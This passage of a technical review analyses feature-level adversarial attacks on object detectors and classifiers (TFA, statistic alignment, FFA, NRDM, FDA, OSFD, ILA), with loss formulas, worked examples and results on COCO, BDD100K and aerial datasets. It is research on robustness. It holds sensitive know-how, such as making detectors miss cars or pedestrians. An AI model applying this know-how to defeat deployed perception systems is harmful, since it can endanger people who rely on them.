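| COCO, separate perturbation per image | 17.2 | 42.1 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| COCO, one universal perturbation | 23.9 | 41.6 | 0.2 | 85.0 |
| COCO, universal, on new images | 22.5 | 42.6 | 0.9 | 78.8 |
| BDD100K, separate perturbation per image | 60.9 | 90.5 | 0.15 | 98.3 |
| BDD100K, one universal perturbation | 67.6 | 88.5 | 0.7 | 96.3 |
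| BDD100K, universal, on new images | 68.9 | 89.3 | 1.1 | 97.4 |

A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker computes over a set of images and adds to each one. For a given target class, one TFA pattern made YOLOv5 report the object in 85.0% of the COCO images on average, and in 78.8% of 200 further images not used to compute it. The outlines of the target objects are recognisable in these patterns. TFA can reuse a pattern because the guide supplies the same target for every image. The original TOG mislabelling attack has to convert the objects already in each image, and its universal version succeeded in only 0.6% of cases on Faster R-CNN and 0.1% on YOLOv5.

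The last test, which Zhang and colleagues call "generalization", uses new images but not new detectors. All the figures in the table are white-box, so they don't measure transfer to other detectors.

TOG-F's 0.2% success rate in the comparison on YOLOv5 looks more like the result of a poor adaptation of TOG than a general limit of output losses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TOG-F fails there because YOLOv5 computes objectness and class scores in the same output layer, so the two goals may pull the perturbation in inconsistent directions. But YOLOv3 also predicts both in one layer, and TOG's own fabrication attack was highly effective on it, although that attack had an easier goal because it accepted false objects of any class.

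TOG-F also did better on Faster R-CNN with one universal perturbation than with a separate perturbation for each image (23.9% against 17.2% on COCO). A perturbation fitted to one image should do at least as well as one that has to work on a thousand, so the 80-step runs on single images probably fell short of TOG-F's best possible result. A better-optimised output attack might therefore narrow the gap on Faster R-CNN too.

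TFA needs a much larger change to succeed against Faster R-CNN than against YOLOv5. With a budget of 4, the attack succeeded on COCO in 48.3% of cases against YOLOv5 and 0.8% against Faster R-CNN. With a budget of 8, the rates were 96.1% and 8.0%, and even at 20 the rate against Faster R-CNN reached only 51.0%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that YOLOv5's features are easier to change. The choice of layer could also produce the difference, and we can't separate the two explanations without knowing which layers were used.

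They also removed the weights one set at a time on COCO. The Faster R-CNN rows below use a budget of 16. The YOLOv5 rows use a budget of 8 because the attack on YOLOv5 almost always succeeds at 16.

| Detector | No weights | Channel weights only | Spatial weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.3 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 42.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 90.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 96.1 |

On YOLOv5, unweighted matching succeeds nine times out of ten, so the weighting that makes TFA novel accounts for little of its success there. The weighting matters much more on Faster R-CNN, where the two sets of weights together add 15.8 percentage points to the success rate, almost twice the sum of what each adds alone. The gain varies widely by class, with the success rate rising from 6.7% to 32.3% for teddy bears but only from 30.0% to 35.9% for cars.

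None of this covers YOLOv8 or later. Those detectors have no objectness output, but an attacker could still compute TFA on them because it needs only a feature map and a class score. On YOLO26, the attacker would have to choose which of the two heads supplies the class score for the channel weights.

### Choosing the guide image

Zhang and colleagues tried several guides per class against Faster R-CNN. For dogs, the success rate ranged from 50.4% to 58.7%, and they conclude that a guide works best when it shows the target object completely and clearly. In their main experiment, which used a randomly chosen guide, the success rate for dogs was only 46.3%. Either the choice of guide changes the success rate by more than the first range, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

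A clear, complete object is a reasonable choice given how TFA computes its weights. If a fence hides half of the dog, the detector's dog score depends on fewer features, and the spatial weights also cover the fence. A second large object in the guide also receives spatial weight, because its activations are positive too. The channel weights remove it only to the extent that the two objects activate different channels.

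The 2019 rule of taking the furthest guide is meant to find an image with very different content, but it partly selects for a different layout. Gao and colleagues point out that the distance between feature maps depends on where things are as well as what they are. If the image under attack has a cat on the left, the furthest photograph of a dog will tend to have its dog on the right. The attack then has to undo that difference in layout within the same pixel budget.

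### When the guide object is in the wrong place

The same dependence on position affects the objective, whichever guide the attacker picks. For example, a channel that is active on dogs might cover a row of four cells. The guide has a dog at the far right, so its features are $(0, 0, 0, 4)$. An image with no dog has features $(0, 0, 0, 0)$, at a squared distance of 16 from the guide. An image with an equally clear dog at the far left has features $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, at a squared distance of 32, twice that of the image with no dog.

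For a classifier, comparing feature maps cell by cell looks like a mistake, because a dog on the left and a dog on the right have the same label. Gao and colleagues show that mirroring a photograph of a dog also roughly mirrors its early feature maps, because convolutional layers preserve the local layout of the image. A cell-by-cell distance therefore penalises the change in position.

A distance tied to position helps when attacking some other networks. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) uses a guide image to attack networks that mark the regions of a picture that would draw a viewer's attention. The attacker wants the marked region to move to its position in the guide. The attack compares the same 32 of 1,024 feature maps in both images, and adds terms for the difference in final predictions and for the visible change to the picture.

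A detector falls between these cases. Its output includes locations, but an attacker who only wants it to report a false dog may not care where the dog appears. Zhang and colleagues' definition of success doesn't include location, yet TFA's spatial weights tie the false dog to the cells the dog occupies in the guide image. If those cells hold a bus in the image under attack, the perturbation has to overwrite the bus, even if placing the dog on empty pavement next to it would take a smaller change.

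### Statistic alignment

Gao and colleagues responded by comparing statistics of the two feature maps instead of their individual cells. Let the perturbed image's map have $M = H \times W$ cells, and let $s_i$ be the list of channel values at cell $i$. Let $t_j$ be the same for the guide. Their first method, Pair-wise Alignment Attack (PAA), treats the cells as two unordered samples and lowers the squared maximum mean discrepancy between them, a standard measure of how different two samples are:

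$$L_{PAA} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two cells are. The formula compares every cell with every other, so shuffling the cells of either map leaves the result unchanged. Gao and colleagues tried a linear kernel $s\cdot t$, a quadratic kernel $(s\cdot t)^2$ and a Gaussian kernel, whose value falls as the distance between two cells grows.

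The choice of kernel determines which statistics have to agree. With the linear kernel, the loss reduces to the squared difference between the two maps' average cells. With the quadratic kernel, it becomes

$$L_{PAA} = \Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i s_i^\top - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j t_j t_j^\top\Big\|_F^2$$

where $s_i s_i^\top$ is the table of products of every pair of channels at cell $i$, and the norm adds up the squared differences between the two averaged tables. This version compares which channels are active together in the same cell. Gao and colleagues state that the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. That is true of the Gaussian kernel but not of the other two, which leave some differences unmeasured.

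Their second method, Global-wise Alignment Attack (GAA), needs much less computation. It takes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma$ of each channel over all cells and lowers

$$L_{GAA} = \|\mu(S)-\mu(T)\| + \|\sigma(S)-\sigma(T)\|$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the two feature maps. In the example with four cells, both dogs give a mean of 1 and a variance of 3, so $L_{GAA}$ is zero between them. The image without a dog has a mean and variance of 0.

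Gao and colleagues tested the methods on four ImageNet classifiers with 5,000 images, a budget of 0.07 (about 18/255) and 20 steps. For each pair of source and victim, they measured how often the victim output the intended class. With randomly chosen target classes, both GAA and quadratic PAA beat the 2019 Euclidean attack in all twelve pairs. The relative gains were large, but the success rates were low. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, for example, the Euclidean attack succeeded 1.78% of the time, GAA 4.22% and quadratic PAA 6.08%.

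When the target was the clean image's second-ranked class, the Euclidean attack rose to 18.86% on that pair and quadratic PAA rose to 37.98%. With the lowest-ranked class as the target, quadratic PAA reached only 1.74%. How far the target class is from the true class evidently matters more than which distance measure the attack uses.

The random-target results complicate the case for feature matching. The Euclidean attack did worse in all twelve pairs than MI-FGSM, an output-loss attack that accumulates gradients over steps. Quadratic PAA did better than MI-FGSM in nine pairs but worse in the three where VGG-19 was the source. The Gaussian kernel, the only one that measures every difference between the two samples, did worse than the quadratic kernel in every pair, so matching the guide more completely did not improve the attack.

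### What a detector loses without position

These experiments involve only classifiers, which usually average or otherwise pool their last feature map into one vector before choosing a label. A YOLO head makes a separate prediction at each cell, using that cell and its neighbours, so the statistics of the whole map can match the target's even when no single cell has features resembling a dog's.

Suppose a detector reports a dog in any cell where an "ear" channel and a "fur" channel add up to more than 3. A guide image with two cells has (ear, fur) values of $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the detector reports a dog in the first cell, where the sum is 4. A perturbed image has values of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so each cell sums to 2 and the detector reports nothing. Each channel has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in both images, so $L_{GAA}$ is zero and the attack stops without producing a dog detection.

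Quadratic PAA would penalise this mismatch, because the average product of ear and fur is 2 in the guide and 0 in the perturbed image, which gives a loss of 8. But the loss does not depend on how the cells are arranged. A large dog covers many cells, and the detector's head uses the pattern around each cell to place the edges of the box. If those cells were scattered across the image, the detector would probably find several fragments or nothing.

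An attacker who matches statistics over the whole feature map also loses control over which object changes. Removing one pedestrian out of five, or placing a false car in a particular lane, requires an objective that refers to particular cells of the map. Whole-map statistics also depend on the size of the guide object, since a dog that fills half the picture raises a channel's mean far more than a small one does. To match the large dog's mean, the attacker has to create one large dog or many small ones.

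### Moving the target to the object

*FFA* (foreground feature approximation, 2024), a preprint on aerial images that also has a peer-reviewed version, keeps position in the comparison and instead moves the target to match. The attacker runs the source detector on the clean image, keeps the boxes that score above 0.75, and compares features only inside them. For a targeted attack, such as making planes look like basketball courts, the attacker cuts a basketball court out of another image, resizes it to fit each box, and pastes the copies onto a blank image at the same locations. Each plane then lines up with a basketball court of the right size, so a cell-by-cell comparison no longer penalises a difference in layout.

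This solution works only for objects that the source detector finds. It gives no location for a false object in an empty part of the image, which is the case TFA handles. It also restricts the perturbation, since FFA changes pixels only inside the boxes.

The untargeted version uses a target with no object in it. The attacker superimposes ten training images to make what the preprint calls a full background image, and crops it at the locations of the detected boxes. The attack then moves the shallow backbone features of each plane or vehicle towards those of the matching crop. Real ground does not look like ten blended aerial photographs, so the blend may work more because it contains no recognisable object than because it resembles empty ground.

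The attacker's task depends on whether the target is empty or contains an object. To remove a plane, the attacker only has to push its score below the threshold. Many kinds of background would do, so matching one arbitrarily chosen background exactly is more than the attack needs. An attacker who only wants objects to vanish can therefore skip the target and simply distort the clean features. To make the detector report a basketball court, however, the attacker must produce a combination of features that the head classifies as one.

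FFA measures the difference between features with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a comparison between probability distributions:

$$L_{feat} = \sum_k f_k(x_{adv})\,\log\frac{f_k(x_{adv})}{f_k(\tilde x)}$$

Here $f_k$ is a feature of the cropped image, $x_{adv}$ the perturbed crop and $\tilde x$ the target crop. The preprint applies this formula to feature values without mentioning that each feature map must first be normalised to sum to one. Without this step, a perfect match does not give the lowest value, so anyone reimplementing the attack should include it.

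The complete objective adds two terms to $L_{feat}$. The first pushes the detector's predicted labels towards "background" or the target class, and the second limits the visible change. In the untargeted attack, both terms have a weight of 0.1, while $L_{feat}$ has a weight of 1. The targeted attack apparently raises the weight of the first term to 1. FFA therefore combines feature matching with a detection-loss attack, so comparing the whole method with TOG does not isolate the effect of the features.

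The preprint tests the untargeted attack on DOTA, an aerial dataset, with seven detectors that predict rotated boxes. Adversarial images computed on Oriented R-CNN lowered that detector's mAP from 84.1 to 3.3. The other six detectors scored between 77.6 and 87.4 on clean images and between 14.2 and 30.2 on the adversarial ones. Each of the seven detectors also served as the source for attacks on the other six. In 41 of these 42 transfer tests, FFA lowered the victim's mAP more than TOG, another attack called CWA, and LGP, the output attack with a fixed number of candidates per object. Its lead over LGP ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 points.

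FFA's lead is less impressive because all seven detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone, the part that FFA attacks, and none is a YOLO model. FFA also has no fixed limit on pixel changes, and its perturbations were more visible than LGP's for every source detector by the preprint's measure. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the larger change. That cannot explain all of it, though, because CWA's perturbations were even more visible and did less damage.

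The targeted tests use another aerial dataset, UCAS-AOD. An attack computed on Oriented R-CNN to make it detect basketball courts in place of planes cut its mAP from 90.1 to 17.5, and it detected 2,719 basketball courts. Many of the false detections carried over to five other detectors, which each found between 1,431 and 1,919 basketball courts in the same images and scored between 34.3 and 45.8 mAP. These mAP scores are higher than those after the untargeted transfers from the same source, but the datasets and loss weights differ. The preprint does not run both attacks on the same images, so it does not show whether adding a chosen object transfers less well than erasing a real one.

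## Distorting features without a chosen target

Without a guide image, an attacker still needs a rule for which direction to move the features, and the attacks below differ mainly in that rule. Let $F = \phi_l(x)$ be the clean image's features at layer $l$, and let $F' = \phi_l(x+\delta)$ be the perturbed image's features at the same layer.

### Moving away from the clean features

The simplest rule is to move $F'$ as far as possible from $F$, in any direction. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, call this the Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM). The attacker raises

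$$L_{NRDM} = \|F'-F\|_2^2$$

within the perturbation budget. The gradient with respect to the perturbed features is $2(F'-F)$, which is zero on the clean image, so the attack cannot start there. Naseer and colleagues therefore add random noise at the first step. After that, each feature's gradient points the way the feature has already moved. If the noise raises a feature from 4 to 4.1, the attack tries to raise it further, and if the noise lowers it to 3.9, the attack tries to lower it further.

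As a result, NRDM rewards strengthening an object's features as much as erasing them. If $F = (4, 1, 0)$, erasing the features gives $(0, 0, 0)$ and doubling them gives $(8, 2, 0)$, and both are at a squared distance of 17 from $F$.

NRDM nevertheless damages detectors. Naseer and colleagues computed it on one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, and tested the resulting images on RetinaNet. The detector's mAP fell from 53.78 to 22.75 with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and to 5.16 with a budget of 16. They did not test an output-loss attack on RetinaNet, so these results do not establish that NRDM transfers to detectors better than such attacks do. They also found that Inception and ResNet classifiers did not allow enough distortion within the budget, and that adding more VGG-16 layers hardly helped.

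*Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) instead lowers the standard deviation of one feature map. This flattens the map, bringing high activations down relative to the rest. Doubling every feature would double the standard deviation, so this objective does not reward it.

### FDA and negative features

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, choose a direction for each activation separately. In their Feature Disruptive Attack, the attacker averages the clean features over all channels at each cell. Activations above the average count as support for the current prediction, and the attack lowers them. It raises the ones below. If $S$ is the set of activations above their cell's average, the attacker raises

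$$L_{FDA} = \log\|F'_{\notin S}\|_2 - \log\|F'_{\in S}\|_2$$

added up over every activation function in the network. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high activation need not support the prediction, but found the rule a usable approximation.

Their most relevant experiment for detectors used a program that captions photographs. Its developers had started its image network from the weights of an Inception-V3 classifier and trained it further for captioning. Ganeshan and colleagues computed the attacks on the original classifier alone, with a budget of 8 and ten steps. Three output-loss attacks lowered the captions' score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 103 to between 47 and 50. FDA lowered it to 4.9, close to the 2.8 that the program scored on pure noise. The feature objective therefore did clearly better in this setting, which resembles the earlier calculation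 with one backbone and different heads. The experiment did not test a victim whose backbone has unrelated weights.

FDA's rule is meant to lower above-average activations and raise below-average ones, but its formula measures their magnitude. This suits networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, because the magnitude of a non-negative number equals its value. YOLOv3's backbone, Darknet-53, uses leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values but keeps them negative, so the rule can move activations the wrong way. Suppose a cell has two channels at −1 and −5, with an average of −3. FDA reduces the magnitude of the above-average −1, which raises it towards 0, and increases the magnitude of the below-average −5, which lowers it towards −6.

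Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, attribute FDA's weak transfer from YOLOv3 to these negative features. In their tests, FDA transferred better than NRDM from two detectors with ResNet backbones, but worse from YOLOv3 and from a detector with a Swin Transformer backbone, whose features can also be negative. FDA still lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 0.1, so the mismatch with YOLOv3 affects transfer far more than white-box success. The problem should be smaller in recent Ultralytics detectors, because their usual activation function, SiLU, never outputs less than about −0.28, but Ding and colleagues did not use any of those detectors as a source.

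Later attacks on classifiers use better estimates of which features matter than FDA's comparison with the average. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes several. The Feature Importance-aware Attack randomly masks parts of the image many times, averages the gradients at one layer, and uses the result as weights. The Pixel2Feature Attack perturbs the important features directly several times before converting them back into pixels.

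### First uses on detectors

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, combined a feature term with an output loss in their attack, UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary). They train a generator network to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass, which takes 0.01 seconds compared with 9.3 for DAG. Training lowers DAG's class loss together with

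$$L_{fea} = \sum_m \big\| A_m \odot (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2$$

where $X_m$ is the feature map at layer $m$ and $R_m$ is a map of random numbers that stays fixed during training. UEA therefore does have a target, but one without content. Wei and colleagues remark that other maps different from $X_m$ would also do.

The weights $A_m$ concentrate the damage on objects. For each pixel, the attacker adds up the confidence scores of all region proposals that cover it and divides the sum by 300, the total number of proposals. A pixel on a car covered by 60 proposals, each with a score of 0.9, gets a weight of 0.18, while a pixel of sky covered by three proposals, each with a score of 0.3, gets 0.003. The attacker then resizes this map of weights to match each feature map.

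UEA's generator, trained against Faster R-CNN, lowered the mAP of SSD300 from 68 to 20, while DAG's images left it at 64. Faster R-CNN and SSD300 share a VGG16 backbone design, which probably helped UEA's attack transfer. When Wei and colleagues trained the generator without the feature term, it still worked on Faster R-CNN but had much less effect on SSD300. However, UEA penalises pixel changes without setting a maximum, so adding the feature term may also have made the perturbations larger. This is a serious possibility because Chow and colleagues measured large pixel changes for UEA.

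Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, made a fairer comparison. They extend RAP by attacking the proposal network's intermediate features instead of its outputs. Over three feature maps, the attacker lowers the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features:

$$L_{f} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3} \frac{F_l\cdot F'_l}{\|F_l\|\,\|F'_l\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so doubling every feature has no effect and the attack has to change the pattern of the features. Like NRDM's distance, it has a zero gradient on the clean image, where the similarity is at its maximum of 1. The algorithm as written starts from the clean image without adding noise. Its first step must therefore come from rounding error or from a detail that Li and colleagues left out.

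The attacks computed each loss on the proposal networks of several Faster R-CNN models, with a perturbation budget of 15 and at most 20 steps. The table gives the resulting mAP of two victims, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, on 1,000 COCO images. Both victims use a MobileNet backbone, unlike the source models.

| Loss | YOLOv2, VGG16 source | YOLOv3, VGG16 source | YOLOv2, ResNet-50 source | YOLOv3, ResNet-50 source |
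|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 37 | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Random noise | 35 | 38 | 35 | 38 |
| Confidence | 32 | 34 | 35 | 38 |
| Box shape | 26 | 27 | 33 | 36 |
| Confidence and features | 13 | 15 | 29 | 32 |
| Box shape and features | 6 | 7 | 25 | 27 |
| Features only | 4 | 5 | 16 | 17 |

The confidence loss computed on ResNet-50 did no more harm to the two YOLO models than random noise. The same loss can produce a strong attack, since the VGG16 version lowered the score of the Faster R-CNN with the same backbone from 47 to 2. Adding an output loss to the feature loss made transfer worse every time. Li and colleagues attribute this to output losses overfitting the proposal network and drawing part of the gradient away from the features.

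The source network affects these attacks almost as much as the loss does. The feature attack reduced YOLOv3 to 5 mAP with VGG-16 as the source, but only to 17 mAP with ResNet-50. Naseer and colleagues had also found VGG-16 to be the best source. Li and colleagues suggest that ResNet's shortcut connections make its gradients less general, but they did not test this.

### Measuring from amplified features

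Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD), the attack by Ding and colleagues, keeps NRDM's squared distance but measures it from a multiple of the clean features:

$$L_{OSFD} = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \frac{1}{N_l}\,\big\|\phi_l(T(x+\delta)) - k\,\phi_l(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The sum covers the $n$ stages of the backbone, and $N_l$ is the number of features at stage $l$. $T$ is a random transformation of the perturbed image. The attacker increases this loss, using $k = 3$. Ding and colleagues treat NRDM as the special case $k = 1$.

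It helps to leave out $T$ at first and consider one layer. The factor $1/N_l$ scales all the layer's gradients equally, so it can be dropped too. Differentiating the square gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial F'} = 2\,(F' - kF)$$

At the start, the perturbed and clean features coincide, and substituting $F' = F$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial F'} = -2\,(k-1)\,F$$

For $F = (4, 1, 0)$ and $k = 3$, this is $(-16, -4, 0)$. For $k = 1$ it is zero, so NRDM needs a random start.

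The attacker follows the gradient to raise the loss, so a negative gradient pushes the feature down. The feature at 4 gets four times the downward push of the feature at 1, and the feature at 0 gets none. Backpropagation adds these pushes at each pixel. Where strong and weak features require opposite changes, the strong ones usually determine the sign of the pixel's change. Strong activations therefore tend to fall first. In a detector's backbone, they lie mostly on objects, so the attack targets objects without using any boxes or labels.

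The downward push also grows as the attack succeeds. Once the first feature has fallen from 4 to 2, its gradient is $2(2-12) = -20$. The gradient would turn upwards only if the feature somehow rose above 12. Expanding the square shows how this differs from NRDM:

$$\|F'-kF\|^2 = \|F'-F\|^2 - 2(k-1)\,F\cdot(F'-F) + (k-1)^2\|F\|^2$$

The first term is NRDM's loss and the last is constant. The middle term rewards the attacker for making the perturbed features point away from the clean ones. In the earlier example, erasing the features raises the OSFD loss from 68 to 153 and doubling them lowers it to 17, although both changes give the same NRDM loss.

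OSFD also avoids FDA's problem with negative values, at least initially. A feature at −2 has a gradient of $+8$, which moves it towards zero, just as a positive feature's gradient does.

### Rotation, resizing and blur

According to Ding and colleagues, the loss without any transformation suppresses all features and transfers less well than most rival feature attacks. They intended the transformation $T$ to also increase the activations around each object, so that other detectors would confuse the object with its background. At each step, the attacker rotates the perturbed image by up to 7 degrees about a point near the centre of an object or of the image. In parallel, the attacker enlarges and pads the image, by at most 10% and by less for small objects. The attacker then applies a Gaussian blur.

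The clean image stays where it is, so the two feature maps no longer line up. For example, suppose one channel has a row of seven cells, with an object in the middle three and weaker activations on either side, and $T$ moves the image one cell to the right.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean features | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean features × 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
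| Moved features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | −6 | −22 | −16 | −16 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the object still overlaps with its own tripled features, so the attack suppresses it. The weak activation in cell 7 now lies over empty background, where the tripled features are still zero, so its gradient is positive and it grows, as Ding and colleagues describe. The object's edge, in cell 6, also grows, although they describe object features as staying below the tripled values. They keep the rotation and resizing small to limit such cases.

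This account relies on several approximations. Ding and colleagues assume that background features are close to zero and that the small random starting perturbation hardly changes the features. They also assume that transforming an image has the same effect as transforming its feature map. In a convolutional network, this is nearly true for shifts by a whole number of strides, away from the image border, but less accurate for rotations. The comparison describes the first step, when the perturbed and clean features are still almost equal. For later steps, Ding and colleagues assume that objects keep stronger features than their surroundings, but a successful attack would reduce or even reverse that difference.

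Averaging over many transformations raises another difficulty. When the image moves right, the weak activation on the object's right lands on background and has a gradient of 2. When the image moves left, the same activation lands on the object, where the tripled value is 12, and its gradient is −22. If the two movements are equally likely, the average gradient is −10, compared with −4 without movement, so in this example the transformation suppresses the surroundings more. Growth is easier to explain further out, where the clean features are near zero whichever way the image moves and the loss pushes any activation the perturbation creates further from zero.

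Ding and colleagues show feature maps in which activations fade on the object and strengthen around it, in both the source and victim models, so the effect seems real in their examples even if the explanation is incomplete. Their account of the blur is also unclear. They describe the operation as a Gaussian blur but say it helps because Gaussian noise produces high activations near the object, although blurring smooths an image rather than adding noise.

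The transformations may help simply by favouring perturbations that survive small movements, as similar transformations do in output attacks on classifiers. Removing all three raised the average victim mAP from 3.9 to 19.5 when Faster R-CNN was the source. But in *TransRPN*, random resizing and padding weakened the VGG16 feature attack, raising YOLOv3's score from 5 to 11. Li and colleagues ran at most 20 steps, which may be too few for an attack whose input changes at every step, while Ding and colleagues ran 200.

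### No guide image, and no chosen result

Distorting features avoids most of the choices that make feature matching difficult. The reference features come from the image under attack, so the attacker doesn't have to find a clear photograph of a guide object, such as a dog, or make sure the object is in the right place. OSFD's loss needs no labels, although its rotation and resizing use the bounding boxes of the objects in the image, which the source detector's predictions could supply.

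A reference taken from each image also makes it harder to reuse a perturbation. NRDM and OSFD, unlike TFA, start from different features for each image and have no common endpoint. Naseer and colleagues compared NRDM with Fast Feature Fool, which uses a single pattern to raise activations in every image. With VGG-16 as the source model for both attacks, Inception-V3's accuracy was 61.7% under the single pattern and 5.1% under NRDM. The two attacks have different objectives, so the need to reuse one pattern may account for only part of the gap.

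The main drawback is that the attacker cannot choose the detector's mistake. Feature matching moves the features toward a chosen point, while OSFD moves them away from one, which can happen in many ways. In Ding and colleagues' examples, the source detector loses the original box but reports many new ones on and around the object. Other detectors also miss the object but do not always add the extra boxes. A large object may break up into several smaller detections. All of these errors lower mAP, the score Ding and colleagues report. But replacing a car's box with a cluster of false ones would not help someone who wants the car to go unnoticed, and an attacker cannot choose to make the detector report a particular class, such as a dog.

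## Choosing layers and weighting them

An attacker who uses several feature maps has to add several distances into one objective. If $D_l$ is the squared distance between current and target features at layer $l$, and $\lambda_l$ is that layer's weight, the objective is

$$D=\sum_l \lambda_l\,D_l$$

If the loss uses only one layer, its weight has no effect on an attack that keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, because multiplying the loss by a positive number doesn't change those signs. With two or more layers, the weights matter at any pixel where the layers' gradients have opposite signs. Leaving the weights out is the same as setting them all to 1, so each layer's influence then depends on the number and size of the values in its feature map.

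### Map size and activation size

For example, three feature maps of 128 × 80 × 80, 256 × 40 × 40 and 512 × 20 × 20 contain 819,200, 409,600 and 204,800 values. The count halves at each step to a coarser grid because the number of cells falls to a quarter while the number of channels doubles. If every feature is 0.5 away from its target, each squared error is 0.25, and the summed squared errors for the three maps are 204,800, 102,400 and 51,200. The finest map then accounts for 57% of the loss and the coarsest for 14%.

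Dividing each distance by the number of elements in its map, as OSFD does, removes this effect. All three terms become 0.25, so each map contributes a third of the loss.

But layers also differ in the typical size of their activations. Suppose the root mean square activation is 1 in the finest map, 2 in the middle one and 4 in the coarsest, and the features in each map miss their targets by half that amount. The squared errors per element are then 0.25, 1 and 4, and the unweighted distances are 204,800, 409,600 and 819,200, so the ratio reverses to 1:2:4. Dividing by element count makes the imbalance worse, at 1:4:16, because the fine map's larger number of elements had partly offset its weaker activations.

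An attacker can instead divide each distance by the feature energy, the sum of the squared target features:

$$\tilde D_l=\frac{\|\phi_l(x+\delta)-\phi_l^*\|_2^2}{\|\phi_l^*\|_2^2}$$

An error of half the typical activation then adds 0.25 at every layer. The table gives each map's share of the loss for the activation sizes above.

| Error in each feature | Distance divided by | 80 × 80 map | 40 × 40 map | 20 × 20 map |
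|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | Nothing | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.5 everywhere | Element count | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 everywhere | Feature energy | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Half the typical activation | Nothing | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Half the typical activation | Element count | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Half the typical activation | Feature energy | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Normalising by energy has one clear advantage over normalising by element count. In a plain stack of convolutions with ReLU, doubling one layer's filters and biases and halving the next layer's filters leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. The squared distance at the first of these layers quadruples, so an attack without energy normalisation would treat two detectors with identical outputs differently. The energy also quadruples, so the ratio stays the same.

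Dividing each layer's term by the energy of the guide image's features has a disadvantage when that energy is close to zero. If the guide image shows a blank wall and one layer barely responds to it, that layer's term becomes very large and dominates the objective. Dividing by the energy of the clean image's features is safer in this case.

### Gradient size

A layer's share of the loss does not determine its share of the gradient, because backpropagation to the pixels multiplies each layer's gradient by a different Jacobian. An attacker can correct for this by computing the gradient of each layer's distance separately, dividing each gradient by its average magnitude over the image, and adding the results.

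For example, three layers might have average gradient sizes of 4, 2 and 1, with gradients of +4, −2 and −1 at one pixel. The plain sum is +1, so the first layer determines which way the pixel moves. Dividing each gradient by its layer's average size gives +1, −1 and −1. These sum to −1, so the pixel moves the other way.

Equalising the gradients can also be a poor choice, because a layer's gradient may be small when its features have almost reached the target. Normalising then restores that layer's full influence when it has little left to correct. If the attacker recomputes the gradient sizes at every step, the attack also stops following one fixed loss, which makes progress harder to monitor. The attacker can avoid this second problem by measuring the sizes once at the start and keeping the resulting weights. With a distortion objective such as NRDM, the attacker must add noise before measuring,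 because the gradient on the clean image is zero.

Some attacks partly normalise their layers without a separate weight. UEA adds up unsquared distances, whose gradients with respect to the features have length 1 whatever the size of the feature map. *TransRPN* averages cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1 at every layer. In both attacks, the layers' Jacobians can still make one layer's effect on the pixels much larger than another's.

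### A rule that needs only the source model

Research on image classifiers has mostly looked for the best single layer, which avoids weighting altogether. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, begin with an adversarial image from an ordinary output-loss attack. Let $\Delta'_l$ be the change that this image causes in the features at layer $l$, and $\Delta''_l$ the change caused by the new image that the attacker is computing. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts again from the clean image and raises

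$$\Delta''_l\cdot\Delta'_l$$

The dot product grows as the features move further in the direction the first attack found. ILA therefore takes its direction from the output loss and uses the chosen layer to increase the size of the change.

To choose the layer, the attacker runs ILA once for each candidate. For each resulting image, the attacker then measures how much further the features have moved than under the first attack:

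$$r(m)=\frac{\|\Delta''_m\|_2}{\|\Delta'_m\|_2}$$

at every layer $m$ of the source model. Plotting $r(m)$ gives one curve per candidate. Many of these curves have a peak, which shows that the first attack left room for a larger change at that depth. Attacks on the last few layers produce no such peak. Huang and colleagues choose the latest layer that still does, which for ResNet-18 was layer 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The attacker needs no victim model at any point.

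Huang and colleagues tested the rule with four classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each classifier served as the source against the other three, with two different starting attacks. In 19 of these 24 transfer tests, the layer chosen by the rule did exactly as well as the best layer found by testing on the victim. The largest gap was 7.3 points, with GoogLeNet as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim. DenseNet-121's accuracy was 58.3% with the rule's layer and 51.0% with the best layer. Huang and colleagues arrived at the rule by comparing the curves with transfer results for these same classifiers, so these tests do not independently confirm it.

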